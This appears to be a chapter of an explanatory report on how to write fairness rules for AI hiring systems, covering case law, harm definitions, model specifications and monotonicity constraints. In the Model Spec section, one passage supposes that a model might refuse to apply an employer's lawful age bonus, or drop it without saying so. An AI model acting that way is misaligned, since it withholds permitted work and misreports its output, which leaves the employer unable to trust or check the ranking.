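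Another objection is that favoring legacies *necessarily* harms non-legacies but only *contingently* harms non-white applicants, because the harm to non-white applicants depends on who the legacies happen to be. Hellman replies that the harm to non-legacies is contingent too, because it depends on scarcity. If Harvard had room for everyone, an applicant would lose nothing by having no alumni in the family.

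She is right about scarcity, but a legacy preference still affects non-legacies and non-white applicants differently. Suppose the preference moves ten places from non-legacies to legacies. Nine of the ten winners are white, and so are five of the ten losers. Non-white applicants gain one place and lose five, a net loss of four. Some years later the alumni have changed, and nine of the ten winners are non-white, while the losers are still evenly divided. Non-white applicants now have a net gain of four. Non-legacies lose ten places in both years. When places are scarce, no change in the pool can make the preference good for non-legacies, but it can help or hurt non-white applicants depending on who is in the pool.

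The own-factor test also separates the two cases. If an inspector changes an applicant's race but not their legacy status, a system that counts only legacy status gives the same result. Hellman's argument therefore works against Roberts's wording, which refers to the number of people admitted from each group, but not against a rule about each candidate's own factor. Using Roberts's wording for an AI would have some odd results, such as counting a bonus for veterans as using sex against women wherever most veterans are men. A rule about each candidate's own factor avoids this but does nothing about the bonus's real effect on women.

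Hellman also notes that Roberts did not need the Zero-Sum Claim, because giving a plus to some races is already disparate treatment. She reads his argument as leaving open whether race may still count as a plus where places are not scarce.

### Losing without being wronged

One reply to Roberts accepts that Ben lost something but denies that anyone wronged him. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may interfere with a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Competition is an awkward case for this principle, since Mill granted that whoever wins a competitive examination "reaps benefit from the loss of others". He answered that people are generally better off if everyone can pursue their aims undeterred by such losses. Society therefore gives disappointed competitors no legal or moral right to be spared these losses, and intervenes only when someone wins by fraud,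 treachery or force.

On this view Ben has no complaint against Ana, who only applied for a job, but he may have one against the employer. Mill's argument is about what competitors may do, and the employer is more like an examiner than a competitor, so the argument doesn't settle how the employer should award points. Ben can agree that the loser of a fair contest has no grievance and still ask whether a fair contest would include five points for age. An employer who is correcting for the bias of past recruiters has a better answer than one who simply prefers older staff.

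### Being passed over and being marked down

People who defend favoring some candidates often say that the employer passed over the others but did not mark them down. If there are only two groups and a fixed number of places, an inspector can't tell the difference from the results, because a bonus for one group produces the same order as an equal penalty for the other. With three groups, the inspector can check whether candidates who received no favor have changed order relative to each other. Suppose the AI adds five points for applicants over 55. A 34-year-old and a 45-year-old both fall behind some older rivals, but their order relative to each other stays the same. If the AI instead takes five points from applicants under 40, the 34-year-old may also fall behind the 45-year-old.

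This difference mattered in the Harvard case. Glater (2024), in *The Elision of Causation in the 2023 Affirmative Action Cases*, points out that the plaintiffs' complaint alleged that Harvard's racial preference "equates to a penalty imposed on Asian-American applicants". But a preference for Black and Latino applicants puts white and Asian American applicants in the same position. If Harvard was also rating Asian Americans below comparable white applicants, ending the preference would not stop it. Glater doesn't accept that the plaintiffs' statistics proved such discrimination. He criticizes the Court for never asking whether the practice it banned had caused the injury the plaintiffs complained of. *Obscuring Asian Penalty with Illusions of Black Bonus* also argues against conflating affirmative action with ceilings on Asian American admissions.

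The majority did cite the 11.1% fall in Asian American admissions. This is evidence that the preference left fewer places for Asian Americans, but it doesn't show that Harvard ranked them below comparable white applicants.

### How much each rejected candidate loses

Rejected applicants often assume that they would have got in if the university had not favored someone else. Liu (2002), in *The Causation Fallacy*, argues that most of them are wrong. His main example is Allan Bakke, a white applicant whom the medical school at the University of California, Davis, rejected in 1973 and again in 1974. The school had 100 places and reserved 16 of them for minority applicants. In 1974, 3,109 people applied through the regular program. Their average chance of a place was

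84 / 3,109 = 2.7% with the reserve, and 100 / 3,109 = 3.2% without it.

The average difference is half a percentage point. This is an upper limit, because Liu assumes that no minority applicant would have won a regular place. Bakke was a stronger candidate than most and reached the interview stage. Among the roughly 520 regular applicants who reached that stage, the average chance of admission was 16.2% with the reserve and would have been 19.2% without it. But in 1974 the school turned away 32 applicants with higher ratings than Bakke's, so 16 more places would probably not have been enough for him. He won an order of admission because the university wanted a Supreme Court ruling on its program and gave up trying to prove that he would have been rejected anyway.

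Liu found a similar pattern in the 1989 records of five selective institutions. Among applicants who scored between 1200 and 1249 on the SAT, a standard entrance test, the institutions admitted 60% of Black applicants and 19.3% of white applicants. If they had admitted the same number from this band without regard to race, the rate for everyone would have been 22.5%. The preference more than doubled the chances of 245 Black applicants and lowered those of 2,816 white applicants by about three percentage points.

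The loss to each person is small because many people share it. Suppose Davis had reserved a single place. The 3,109 regular applicants would have competed for 99 places instead of 100, and the average chance would have fallen by

100 / 3,109 − 99 / 3,109 = 1 / 3,109,

or about 0.03 percentage points. Adding up this loss over all 3,109 applicants gives exactly one place. With twice as many applicants, each would lose half as much, and the total would still be one place. A school that reserves 16 places can truthfully tell each regular applicant that the reserve probably made no difference to them, but it can't conclude that the reserve cost regular applicants nothing. On Liu's assumption, it cost them 16 places.

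Measuring the loss in percentage points also makes it look smaller. The reserve cut a regular applicant's chance at Davis from 3.2% to 2.7%, a loss of about a sixth. That fraction would have been the same with 300 applicants or 30,000, because it depends only on the share of places the school reserves.

An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. If a school ranks its applicants and reserves one of 100 places for someone lower down the list, only the person ranked 100th loses out. At Davis, that person was hard to identify because grades and test scores were only part of the decision. An employer using an AI can often identify the person by ranking the applicants again without the factor. For the three traineeships, this shows that C lost a place because of D's disability bonus. Liu's argument is therefore less helpful to an employer whose rankings are easy to reproduce.

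It also works best when there are many applicants for each place and the favored group is small. Liu warns that these conditions hold less consistently in employment than in education. They don't hold for Ben, whose chance fell from 1 to 0.

Liu also separates two meanings of the claim that a preference caused a rejection. In 1995 Kirby Tracy, who was white, applied to the University of Georgia with an SAT score of 830. The university's minimum was 800 for Black applicants and 980 for white applicants. A court found that Tracy would have been rejected even if the university had ignored race, so the preference made no difference compared with the no-use baseline. But he would have been admitted if he had been Black, so his race caused the rejection under an own-factor test.

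Liu takes the second complaint seriously. American courts treat being unable to compete on an equal footing as an injury in itself, even for someone who would have lost anyway. But he objects when people present this injury as the loss of a place.

### Whether the difference is only in the wording

The economist Thomas Schelling used a classroom exercise about taxes to show how much such judgments depend on wording. According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he asked his students whether the tax exemption for each child should be larger for the rich than for the poor, and almost all of them said no. He then pointed out that the tax code could have treated a family with two children as the standard case and charged couples with fewer children extra. When he asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, the students thought the rich should pay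 more.

No tax code can satisfy both of the students' answers. Suppose a rich couple without children pays $2,000 more in tax than a rich couple with two, and for poor couples the difference is $1,000. The law can describe this difference as an exemption for children or as a surcharge on the childless without changing any family's bill. But the students thought it unfair for the rich to receive a larger exemption and fair for them to pay a larger surcharge.

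When places are fixed, a bonus for disabled applicants and an equal penalty on everyone else likewise produce the same outcome. Someone who approves of the bonus but would object to the penalty is responding to the description, unless they can point to something else that differs, such as the employer's reason. A tax code has no obvious neutral number of children, but a ranking can at least be compared with one that ignores disability. By that comparison, C loses a traineeship whether the rule is described as a bonus or a penalty.

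### Two definitions of harm

Computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to avoid it. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action. When the outcomes are certain, the harm of action *a* compared with default *a*₀ is

*h* = max(0, *U*(*a*₀) − *U*(*a*)),

where *U* measures how well off the person is. If getting a place is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the result for C depends on the default. If the default is to rank everyone without considering disability, then *U*(*a*₀) is 1, *U*(*a*) is 0, and the bonus harms C. If the default is to take on no trainees at all, both values are 0 and nobody is harmed.

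Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative would have been and is also below the default level. The second condition rules out some cases that few people would call harm. For example, if a man considers giving his neighbor a bicycle but keeps it, the neighbor is worse off than he might have been, but going without an unexpected gift does not put him below the default level.

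Whether C was harmed now depends on what an applicant can normally expect. If the default level is having no traineeship, as every applicant starts out, C missed a benefit but suffered no harm. If it is the place that C's qualifications would have earned, C was harmed.

The more modest default excuses penalties as well as favors. Suppose Ana had scored 84 to Ben's 82 and lost because the AI took off five points for her age. She still started and ended without the job, so by this standard the AI did not harm her, and a rule against harmful uses would not forbid the penalty. To condemn the penalty but excuse the favor, the default must be defined so that candidates may expect not to lose points for their age but may not expect others to gain no points for theirs. This restates the one-sided rule, so neither definition can justify it, though both require the rule's author to specify what candidates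 are entitled to expect.

### How language models judge acts and omissions

A language model given the rule as an instruction has to make some of these judgments itself, and how a user describes the choice may affect them. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models for *omission bias*, a preference for not acting even when rewording the choice reverses the result of not acting. In one of their dilemmas, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the other, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both asking and objecting lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so it can't be following a view about what is best for the deer.

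Across 218 pairs of this kind, the share in which a model answered "no" to both versions ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger model showed less of the bias than the smaller one. But Gemini 2.0 Flash intervened in both versions of 22.7% of the pairs, which is the opposite inconsistency. Lee and colleagues also report that a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people, though it used only 13 pairs of scenarios.

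These dilemmas did not involve hiring, and most of the eight models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Lee and colleagues also picked dilemmas on which moral theories disagreed. The rate of omission bias averaged about 30% on those dilemmas and about 12% on a random sample of the ones they left out.

Still, a hiring choice can have the same structure. An employer could show a model a shortlist that includes C and ask whether to replace C with D because D is disabled. Or it could show a shortlist that includes D and ask whether to replace D with C. A model with omission bias would leave both lists alone, so whoever was already on the list would get the place. Asking the model to score each applicant separately avoids giving either this advantage.

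Changing the prompt is a less certain remedy. When Lee and colleagues told models to state a moral principle before answering, omission bias fell on average, but the models also intervened in both versions more often. Asking them to imagine the reversed situation increased omission bias on average.

### What each side has to concede

Anyone who says that every favor harms the other candidates must say the same of favors for experience, good grades or musical talent, and so needs a further reason to object to favors based on age or disability. In a large pool, most of the rejected candidates would have been rejected even without the favor.

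If favoring one candidate changes the result, somebody else loses a place, and a second run of the AI may show who. People who say the favor harms nobody can argue that this person had no right to the place, but they have to give a reason beyond calling the adjustment a bonus.

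## Choosing whom the rule protects

C missed out on a traineeship because D got four points for being disabled. Whether C can complain under the rule depends on whom the rule protects. Legislators and judges have answered that question differently for age, disability, race and sex, and someone writing a rule can adopt their answers even where no law requires it.

### What each extra group costs

Suppose an employer has ten places to fill. An AI that ignored age would give six of them to applicants over 40, two to applicants aged 25 to 40, and two to applicants under 25. If the rule protects only the over-40s, the AI can move up to four more places to them. If it also protects the under-25s, the AI can move only the two places that the middle group would have received. If it protects everyone, the AI can't move any.

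This follows from the arithmetic of fixed places. If *qᵢ* is again a candidate's chance under the no-use baseline and *pᵢ* the chance when the system uses the factor, then

Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) over the protected = Σ (*qⱼ* − *pⱼ*) over the rest ≤ Σ *qⱼ* over the rest.

The only extra places the AI can give protected candidates are those that unprotected candidates would otherwise have won. Each group the rule's author adds to the protected list therefore leaves fewer extra places for the groups already on it.

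### Age: protecting whoever is older

The main American law on age discrimination at work, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, covers workers who are at least 40. It forbids discrimination "because of such individual's age", which leaves open whether a 45-year-old has a claim when an employer favors a 55-year-old. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics Land Systems, Inc. v. Cline* (2004) that the Act does not stop employers from favoring older workers over younger ones.

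In 1997 General Dynamics and the United Auto Workers union agreed to end health benefits for future retirees, except for current workers who were 50 or older. Workers in their forties objected that they had lost the benefit because of their age. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal age discrimination law, agreed with them. The Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, holding that an employer may favor an older worker over a younger one even when the law covers both.

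Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, relied mostly on the problem that Congress wanted to solve. A 1965 report by the Secretary of Labor had found that almost three in five employers in a survey set age limits for new staff, most often between 45 and 55. The Court found no sign in the long record of congressional hearings that workers had complained about favors to older workers. Souter added that a Congress worried about the young would hardly have left everyone under 40 out of the law's protection. He wrote, "The enemy of 40 is 30, not 50." He also pointed to other federal laws that treat older people better, such as the tax rule that lifts a penalty on early pension withdrawals at age 59½.

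Based on the wording alone, the workers had a good case. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, read "age" as any age and accused the majority of narrowing a general ban to the main problem that prompted it. One of the law's sponsors had told the Senate in 1967 that employers could not use age to choose between two applicants, "whichever way" the decision went, and the EEOC had adopted the same interpretation in a regulation. Justice Antonin Scalia would have deferred to the agency. The majority's evidence about who had suffered age discrimination is more persuasive than its reading of the word "age". In 2007 the EEOC rewrote its regulation to match the ruling.

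An AI can break a rule that protects "people over 40" while keeping one that protects "whoever is older." Suppose Maya, who is 46 and has 83 points, also applies for the job that Ana and Ben want. An AI that ignored age would choose Maya, but if applicants over 55 get five extra points, Ana wins with 85. This breaks a rule that nobody over 40 may lose out because the AI considered age. It doesn't break a rule that nobody may lose out for being *older*. Maya would also have lost at 30, but at 58 she would have received the five points and won. The workers in *Cline* were in her position.

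This second promise is a monotonicity constraint on a candidate's chance of a place:

*pᵢ*(age *a* + *δ*, others) ≥ *pᵢ*(age *a*, others) for every *δ* > 0.

When the AI scores each file separately, any bonus that never shrinks with age satisfies the rule. A bonus only for applicants aged 45 to 60 breaks the rule, because a 61-year-old would do better if they were a year younger.

The rule is coherent because ages come in an order. For any two rivals, it protects only the older one from losing out because of age, so they can never both have a complaint. The AI may prefer a 52-year-old to a 42-year-old because of age, but not the reverse. Other factors with a natural order, such as years out of work or household income, can work the same way. Race and religion have no such order, so anyone writing a one-sided rule about them has to name the groups it protects.

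An ordered rule gives the young no protection. That suited Congress in 1967, but an AI, unlike employers then, might mark down recent graduates. British and EU law protect workers of every age from age discrimination but let employers justify some differences in treatment. A rule-writer who expects the AI to penalize people at both ends of the scale could protect both groups and let the middle bear the losses, with the disadvantage worked out above.

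### Disability and pregnancy: protecting one value

The Americans with Disabilities Act is one-sided in a simpler way. Since 2008 it has expressly barred people without a disability from claiming discrimination because they lack one. Congress added the bar when it changed the Act's main prohibition from protecting a "qualified individual with a disability" to forbidding discrimination "on the basis of disability". A court might otherwise have read the new wording as also protecting people without disabilities. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar provision.

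Under such a rule, the employer may not mark D down for being disabled but has promised C, who is not disabled, nothing about disability. C therefore has no complaint about D's four points, and the employer has no conflicting promises to keep.

The law is less clear when an employer favors only some disabled people. The American provision bars claims by people *without* a disability, so it would not stop a disabled applicant from complaining that the employer had favored people with a different disability.

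An author meets the same difficulty on protecting several values at once. Suppose the rule protects both blind and deaf applicants, and the AI gives six points for blindness and four for deafness. A deaf applicant who misses a place by one point would have won it if blind instead. Under the own-factor test, protecting blindness requires

*p*(blind) ≥ *p*(deaf),

and protecting deafness requires the opposite, so the two chances have to be equal. The author can give both groups the same favor. Alternatively, the author can promise each group only that its members will do no worse than if they had neither disability, and then the favors may differ in size. The rule has to specify which comparison applies, because "never against a disabled applicant" is compatible with both.

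Pregnancy law offers a different model, in which the legislature sets a minimum that others may exceed. In *California Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Guerra* (1987), a bank challenged a California law that gave employees up to four months of unpaid leave while they were unable to work because of pregnancy or childbirth, and the right to return to their jobs afterward. Lillian Garland, a receptionist at the bank, had come back from leave to find her job filled. The bank argued that federal law required employers to treat pregnant workers the same as other workers who were similarly unable to work, so California could not require more for them.

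The Supreme Court disagreed. It treated the federal protection as a minimum for pregnancy benefits, not a maximum, and noted that California's law covered only the period of actual physical disability. The Court added that an employer could obey both laws by giving comparable leave to other workers who were unable to work.

That last answer helps much less in a ranking. An employer can extend leave to everyone who needs it, but it can't put all six applicants in the top three. A floor works in a fixed pool only if the author specifies the minimum it guarantees, for example that no pregnant applicant will have a lower chance than she would under the no-use baseline.

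### Protecting everyone

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against workplace discrimination on grounds other than age, protects everyone. It forbids an employer to discriminate "against any individual" because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Protects Majority Groups From Discrimination*. In *Cline*, the Supreme Court contrasted these words with "age". Souter wrote that people use age discrimination to mean discrimination against the old, but don't use "race" to mean only Black people or "sex" to mean only women. He cited earlier decisions under which Title VII protects white workers as well as Black ones, and men as well as women.

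Some courts nevertheless held majority-group workers to a higher standard. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who had worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services for more than 20 years, alleged that it had passed her over for a lesbian colleague and later replaced her with a gay man. The appeals court required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. According to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement on June 5, 2025. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote, in a passage PBS quoted, that Congress had set "the same protections for every 'individual'", whether in a majority or a minority.

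In *Ames*, the Court decided what a worker has to prove, but not whether Ames had suffered discrimination. The ruling still stops courts from demanding more evidence from some groups than from others, which is one way a rule for everyone can become one-sided in practice.

A rule against counting a trait against people becomes two-sided once it protects everybody, even though the word "against" suggests a one-sided rule. Suppose an employer tells an AI never to count race against any applicant, and the AI adds points for Black applicants. A white applicant who just misses a place can say that he would have got it if he had been Black, and the rule protects him too. As with C and disability, the AI can satisfy both groups only if no applicant's chance depends on their own race.

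Adding places doesn't solve this. Suppose the employer takes everyone who reaches 80 and gives Black applicants four extra points. A white applicant who scores 78 is no worse off than under the no-use baseline, since he would have been rejected anyway. But he would have passed with the four points, so under the own-factor test he fares worse because of his race. Someone writing a rule that protects everyone but still permits favors where places are plentiful therefore has to measure harm from the no-use baseline. Title VII applies to how the employer treats each individual, so having a place for every qualified applicant would not by itself excuse the bonus.

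The US Supreme Court allowed an exception in 1979 and 1987, when it approved voluntary plans that favored Black workers and women in jobs from which employers had traditionally excluded them, provided that the plans were limited. The standing of those decisions has been uncertain since the Court ruled against Harvard in 2023. An author writing a rule for race or sex in American hiring should start from a two-sided rule and treat any preference for one group as an exception that needs legal advice.

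### Favors that only break ties

European law allows a narrower preference. An employer may favor a member of an under-represented group when the candidates are otherwise equal. Three decisions of the European Court of Justice set the limits of this preference.

The city of Bremen gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half of the relevant posts. Eckhard Kalanke lost a promotion in the parks department to a woman under this rule. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow rules that gave women absolute and unconditional priority. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule for teachers in North Rhine-Westphalia because that rule allowed a man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate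 of the under-represented sex over a better qualified rival, unless the gap in qualifications was so large that the appointment would not be objective.

Section 159 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 follows a similar pattern. An employer may favor a candidate if it reasonably thinks that people who share the candidate's characteristic are at a disadvantage or under-represented. The candidate must be as qualified as the rival, the favor must be proportionate, and the employer must not have a policy of favoring that group. The section does not name a protected value in advance, so it can help a woman who applies to be an engineer and a man who applies to teach in a primary school.

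Breaking a tie in one person's favor still lowers the other person's chances. If Ana and Ben tie for one job and the employer would otherwise draw lots, each has a one-half chance. Breaking the tie in Ana's favor raises her chance to 1 and lowers Ben's to 0, but Ben doesn't lose to someone less qualified. The tie-break therefore limits how far a favor can depart from the merit ranking, but not how many people lose places.

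How often ties occur depends largely on how finely the AI scores people. Ana's 80 and Ben's 82 are different scores out of 100, but on a scale from 1 to 5 both might get a 4. An employer can create as many ties as it likes by making the scale coarser. Cheshire Police did something similar when 127 candidates passed the same stage of recruitment and it treated them as equally qualified, then favored some of them. An employment tribunal ruled against the force in 2019. The author should therefore decide what counts as a tie before seeing the applicants, and be able to show that the scores can't reliably separate the people the rule treats as equal.

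A standing instruction for an AI to choose the woman in every tie resembles the automatic priority that the court rejected in *Kalanke*, and it looks like the kind of policy that section 159 excludes. A safer design has the AI report the tie and leave the choice to a person who can consider both candidates' circumstances. That person needs to read the files, because approving the woman every time would again amount to a policy.

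### The Colorado dispute

Colorado's 2024 AI act defined algorithmic discrimination with the one-sided word "disfavors", but did not limit protection to particular races or to one sex. Such a rule makes it hard to favor some people, because the others can say that the system disfavored them. The act allowed some favoring through its exemption for widening a pool of applicants.

xAI filed its lawsuit against the act on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department, seeking to intervene, objected both to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to the exemption, which it described as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity. On its view, the state was excusing discrimination in the direction it approved of.

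The objection to the exemption is strongest for race. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds the states, and courts review a state's use of race most strictly. They are much more lenient about age and disability. A similar exemption limited to older and disabled applicants would be far easier to defend, which is a reason to draft the rule separately for each factor.

The act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer. The firm also notes a Trump administration executive order challenging state AI laws. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support,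 according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and covers fewer systems. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the 2024 act regulated all "high risk" AI, whereas the replacement applies only to automated tools used in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs and education. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the tools must "materially influence" the decision, and xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law's January 2027 start.

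Employers in Colorado still have to obey the older discrimination laws. The new law also voids contract clauses that would compensate a party for its own discriminatory acts with these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026), so an employer can't rely on an AI supplier's promise to cover the cost of the employer's own discrimination.

Those older laws set different rules for different factors. Under federal law, an employer may favor older applicants over younger ones and disabled applicants over others, but it generally may not favor applicants for their race or sex. The same AI may need a one-sided rule for age and disability and a two-sided rule for race and sex. A single instruction never to use "protected characteristics" against anyone would not make this distinction.

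### What AI developers tell their models

A business that uses a language model also has to consider the developer's rules. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has a section on fairness (OpenAI, 2025). Under that section, a model helping users make decisions should not "discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits" unless the law or the context requires it. The example of a justified exception is an age restriction on a service.

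This rule is two-sided because it forbids preference as well as discrimination. It covers everyone a user's decision concerns, including an applicant who never talks to the model. OpenAI illustrates it with identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem by two students, Mike and Maria. A model that gives Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5 breaks the rule, and so does a model that gives Maria the higher mark.

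OpenAI placed this section at the "root" level, so neither a business nor a user could override it. American age law permits Ana and Ben's employer to give Ana five extra points but doesn't require it to, so the legal exception does not apply. The employer could argue that its written policy makes the points "contextually required", but the example of an age-restricted service suggests a stricter standard. A model that followed the 2025 wording closely might refuse to add the points, or leave them out without saying so.

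OpenAI has since reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 29, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them "philosophically and practically similar" overall, though with many changes of wording. He also reports a new note that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An employer who plans to rely on the fairness rule should take its wording from the current version.

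Anthropic instead ties its rule for its Claude models to the law. The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to refuse to facilitate illegal discrimination against users based on protected characteristics, even if the business deploying it instructs otherwise. In American hiring, this rule is one-sided for age and disability and largely two-sided for race and sex. In a country that protects workers of all ages, it may be two-sided for age as well.

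The clause also covers fewer people than OpenAI's. It covers an applicant who answers questions from a Claude-based interviewer, because that applicant is a user, but not one whose résumé a recruiter pastes into Claude, because the recruiter is then the user. Claude would have to protect the second applicant through its more general concern for people outside the conversation, which does not settle whether a favor for Ana wrongs Ben. OpenAI's 2025 wording gives an inspector something definite to check, while Anthropic's leaves more to the model's judgment and the employer's instructions. This fits the contrast Mowshowitz draws between OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

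Neither text can replace the author's choice of whom to protect. If the author wants Ana to receive five points, the instruction should name older applicants as the protected group, state that the law permits favoring them, and tell the model to report any refusal to do so.

### The choices compared

The evidence the Court used in *Cline* is a good guide for choosing among these options. A rule's author can ask which groups have suffered penalties, whether anyone has suffered from the opposite treatment, and whether the AI shows the same pattern as the people it replaces. The answers, and therefore the best choice, may differ from one factor to the next.

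| Whom the rule protects | Example | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with one named value | Disability under American law | It is simple, and leaves the most room for favors | The author has to justify leaving everyone else out |
| People with any of several named values | A rule for blind and deaf applicants | It reaches more of the people who suffer penalties | Favors must be equal, unless the rule compares each group only with people outside all of them |
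| Whoever is further along an order | Age under American law after *Cline* | Two rivals can never both have a complaint, and favors can vary in size | People at the other end have no protection |
| An under-represented group, in ties only | *Marschall* and section 159 | Nobody loses to a less qualified rival | Someone has to define a tie, and automatic use may be unlawful |
| Everyone | Title VII and OpenAI's 2025 wording | It is easy to explain and check, and nobody has to choose a group | It rules out favors that change a person's own chance, apart from any stated exceptions |
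| Whomever the law protects | The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution | It changes with the law | Its direction varies by country and factor, so the author has to look it up |

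## Writing the rule into a ranking system

Once an employer has decided that its rule protects disabled applicants, an engineer can build the rule into the system by limiting how it scores each file, requiring a minimum number of disabled applicants near the top of the list, or setting places aside for them. Each design guarantees something different, and none guarantees everything that "never against" seems to imply. A language model that ranks people directly has no visible scoring formula to adjust, so the employer also needs to know how to state the rule in words.

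### Limiting the score

A monotonicity constraint is the most literal version of a one-sided rule. For a yes-or-no factor such as disability, it requires

*f*(*x*, disabled) ≥ *f*(*x*, not disabled) for every *x*,

where *f* is the score and *x* is everything else in the file. If two applicants differ only in disability, the disabled one can never get the lower score. The constraint permits a bonus of any size, including none.

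Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce a model that behaves this way, as Wang and Gupta showed in 2020 with records of American law students. They trained models to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam from the student's college grade average and score on the law school entrance test (the LSAT). If a law school used their neural network's predictions to admit students, it would favor a grade average of 2.7 over one of 3.5 among applicants with an LSAT score of 15. Among applicants with a grade average of 2.5, it would favor an LSAT score of 10 over one of 15. Gradient boosted trees, another common type of model, produced the same kind of error.

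The models were trained on 19,064 examples, but some combinations of grades and test scores were rare, so a few unusual students could distort the predictions for those combinations. Accurate data can cause the problem too. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7. If its graduates did well on the bar exam, a model could learn that 2.7 is a better grade than 3.5.

Their remedy was a model that adds up a separate curve for each input:

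*f* = *c*₁(grade average) + *c*₂(LSAT score).

Training can change the shape of each curve but can't make it slope downward, so raising either input can't lower the total.

| Model | Constraints | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of curves | none | 94.93% | 94.89% |
| Sum of curves | grades and LSAT | 94.90% | 94.97% |
| Neural network | none | 94.97% | 94.89% |
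| Gradient boosted trees | none | 95.04% | 94.80% |

The constraints don't seem to reduce accuracy, but a reduction would have been hard to detect in this dataset. About 94.9% of the students passed the bar exam, so a model that predicted a pass for everybody would have been about as accurate as any of the four.

Credit data provide a better test. Wang and Gupta also predicted which of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users would default, using six constraints to ensure that paying a bill earlier never counted against anyone. Accuracy on new data fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. They attributed the drop to chance because accuracy on the training data barely changed. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compared constrained and unconstrained models on several credit datasets. The constraints often lowered ranking accuracy, the models' ability to place risky borrowers above safe ones, by less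 than one percentage point. They had a larger effect on calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates. An employer that fills a fixed number of places from the top of a list mainly needs an accurate ranking, but one that uses a pass mark also needs well-calibrated scores.

Accuracy is also a questionable standard when the training data record biased decisions, because a constraint that stops a model from copying the bias will make it look less accurate.

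### Why the protected group can still score lower

A model can satisfy the constraint for every individual and still give the protected group a lower average score. Suppose an AI gives 80 points to applicants with an unbroken work history and 60 to those with a gap, then adds four points for applicants who are disabled. If half of the disabled applicants and a tenth of the others have a gap, the disabled applicants average 74 points and the others average 78.

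| | Not disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a gap | 80 | 84 |
| Score with a gap | 60 | 64 |
| Share with a gap | 10% | 50% |
| Average score | 78 | 74 |

Disabled applicants score four points higher than non-disabled applicants with the same work history, but four points lower on average overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. If the employer hired everyone with at least 80 points, it would take 90% of the non-disabled applicants and 50% of the disabled ones.

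Wang and Gupta prove that the constraint does put some limit on the gap between the averages. For each work history, divide the share of non-disabled applicants who have it by the share of disabled applicants who have it, and let *C* be the largest of these ratios. If no score is negative, then

average score of non-disabled applicants ≤ *C* × average score of disabled applicants.

The proof starts by replacing each non-disabled applicant's score with the score they would get if they were disabled. Under the constraint, this can't lower their average, and here it raises it from 78 to 82. Applicants with the same history now have the same score in both groups, so the groups' averages differ only because some histories are more common in one group. No history is more than *C* times as common among non-disabled applicants as among disabled applicants, so the non-disabled group's average can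 be at most *C* times the disabled group's.

In the example, *C* is 90/50 = 1.8, and the lemma guarantees only that 78 is no more than 1.8 × 74 = 133.2. The limit is useful when the two groups have similar records and *C* is close to 1, but otherwise it can allow a very large gap. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) likewise warns lenders that a monotonicity constraint controls the direction in which an input moves the score, but the score can still have a disparate impact on some groups.

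Equal group averages don't protect individuals either. Wang and Gupta describe a sports team that accepts every man above a certain height and every woman below it. The team could accept men and women at the same rate while turning away every tall woman because of her sex. Anyone writing a rule to protect both individuals and groups has to state a requirement for each. In the scoring example, raising the bonus from four points to eight would equalize the averages and still satisfy the constraint.

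### Building the constraint in, or checking for it afterward

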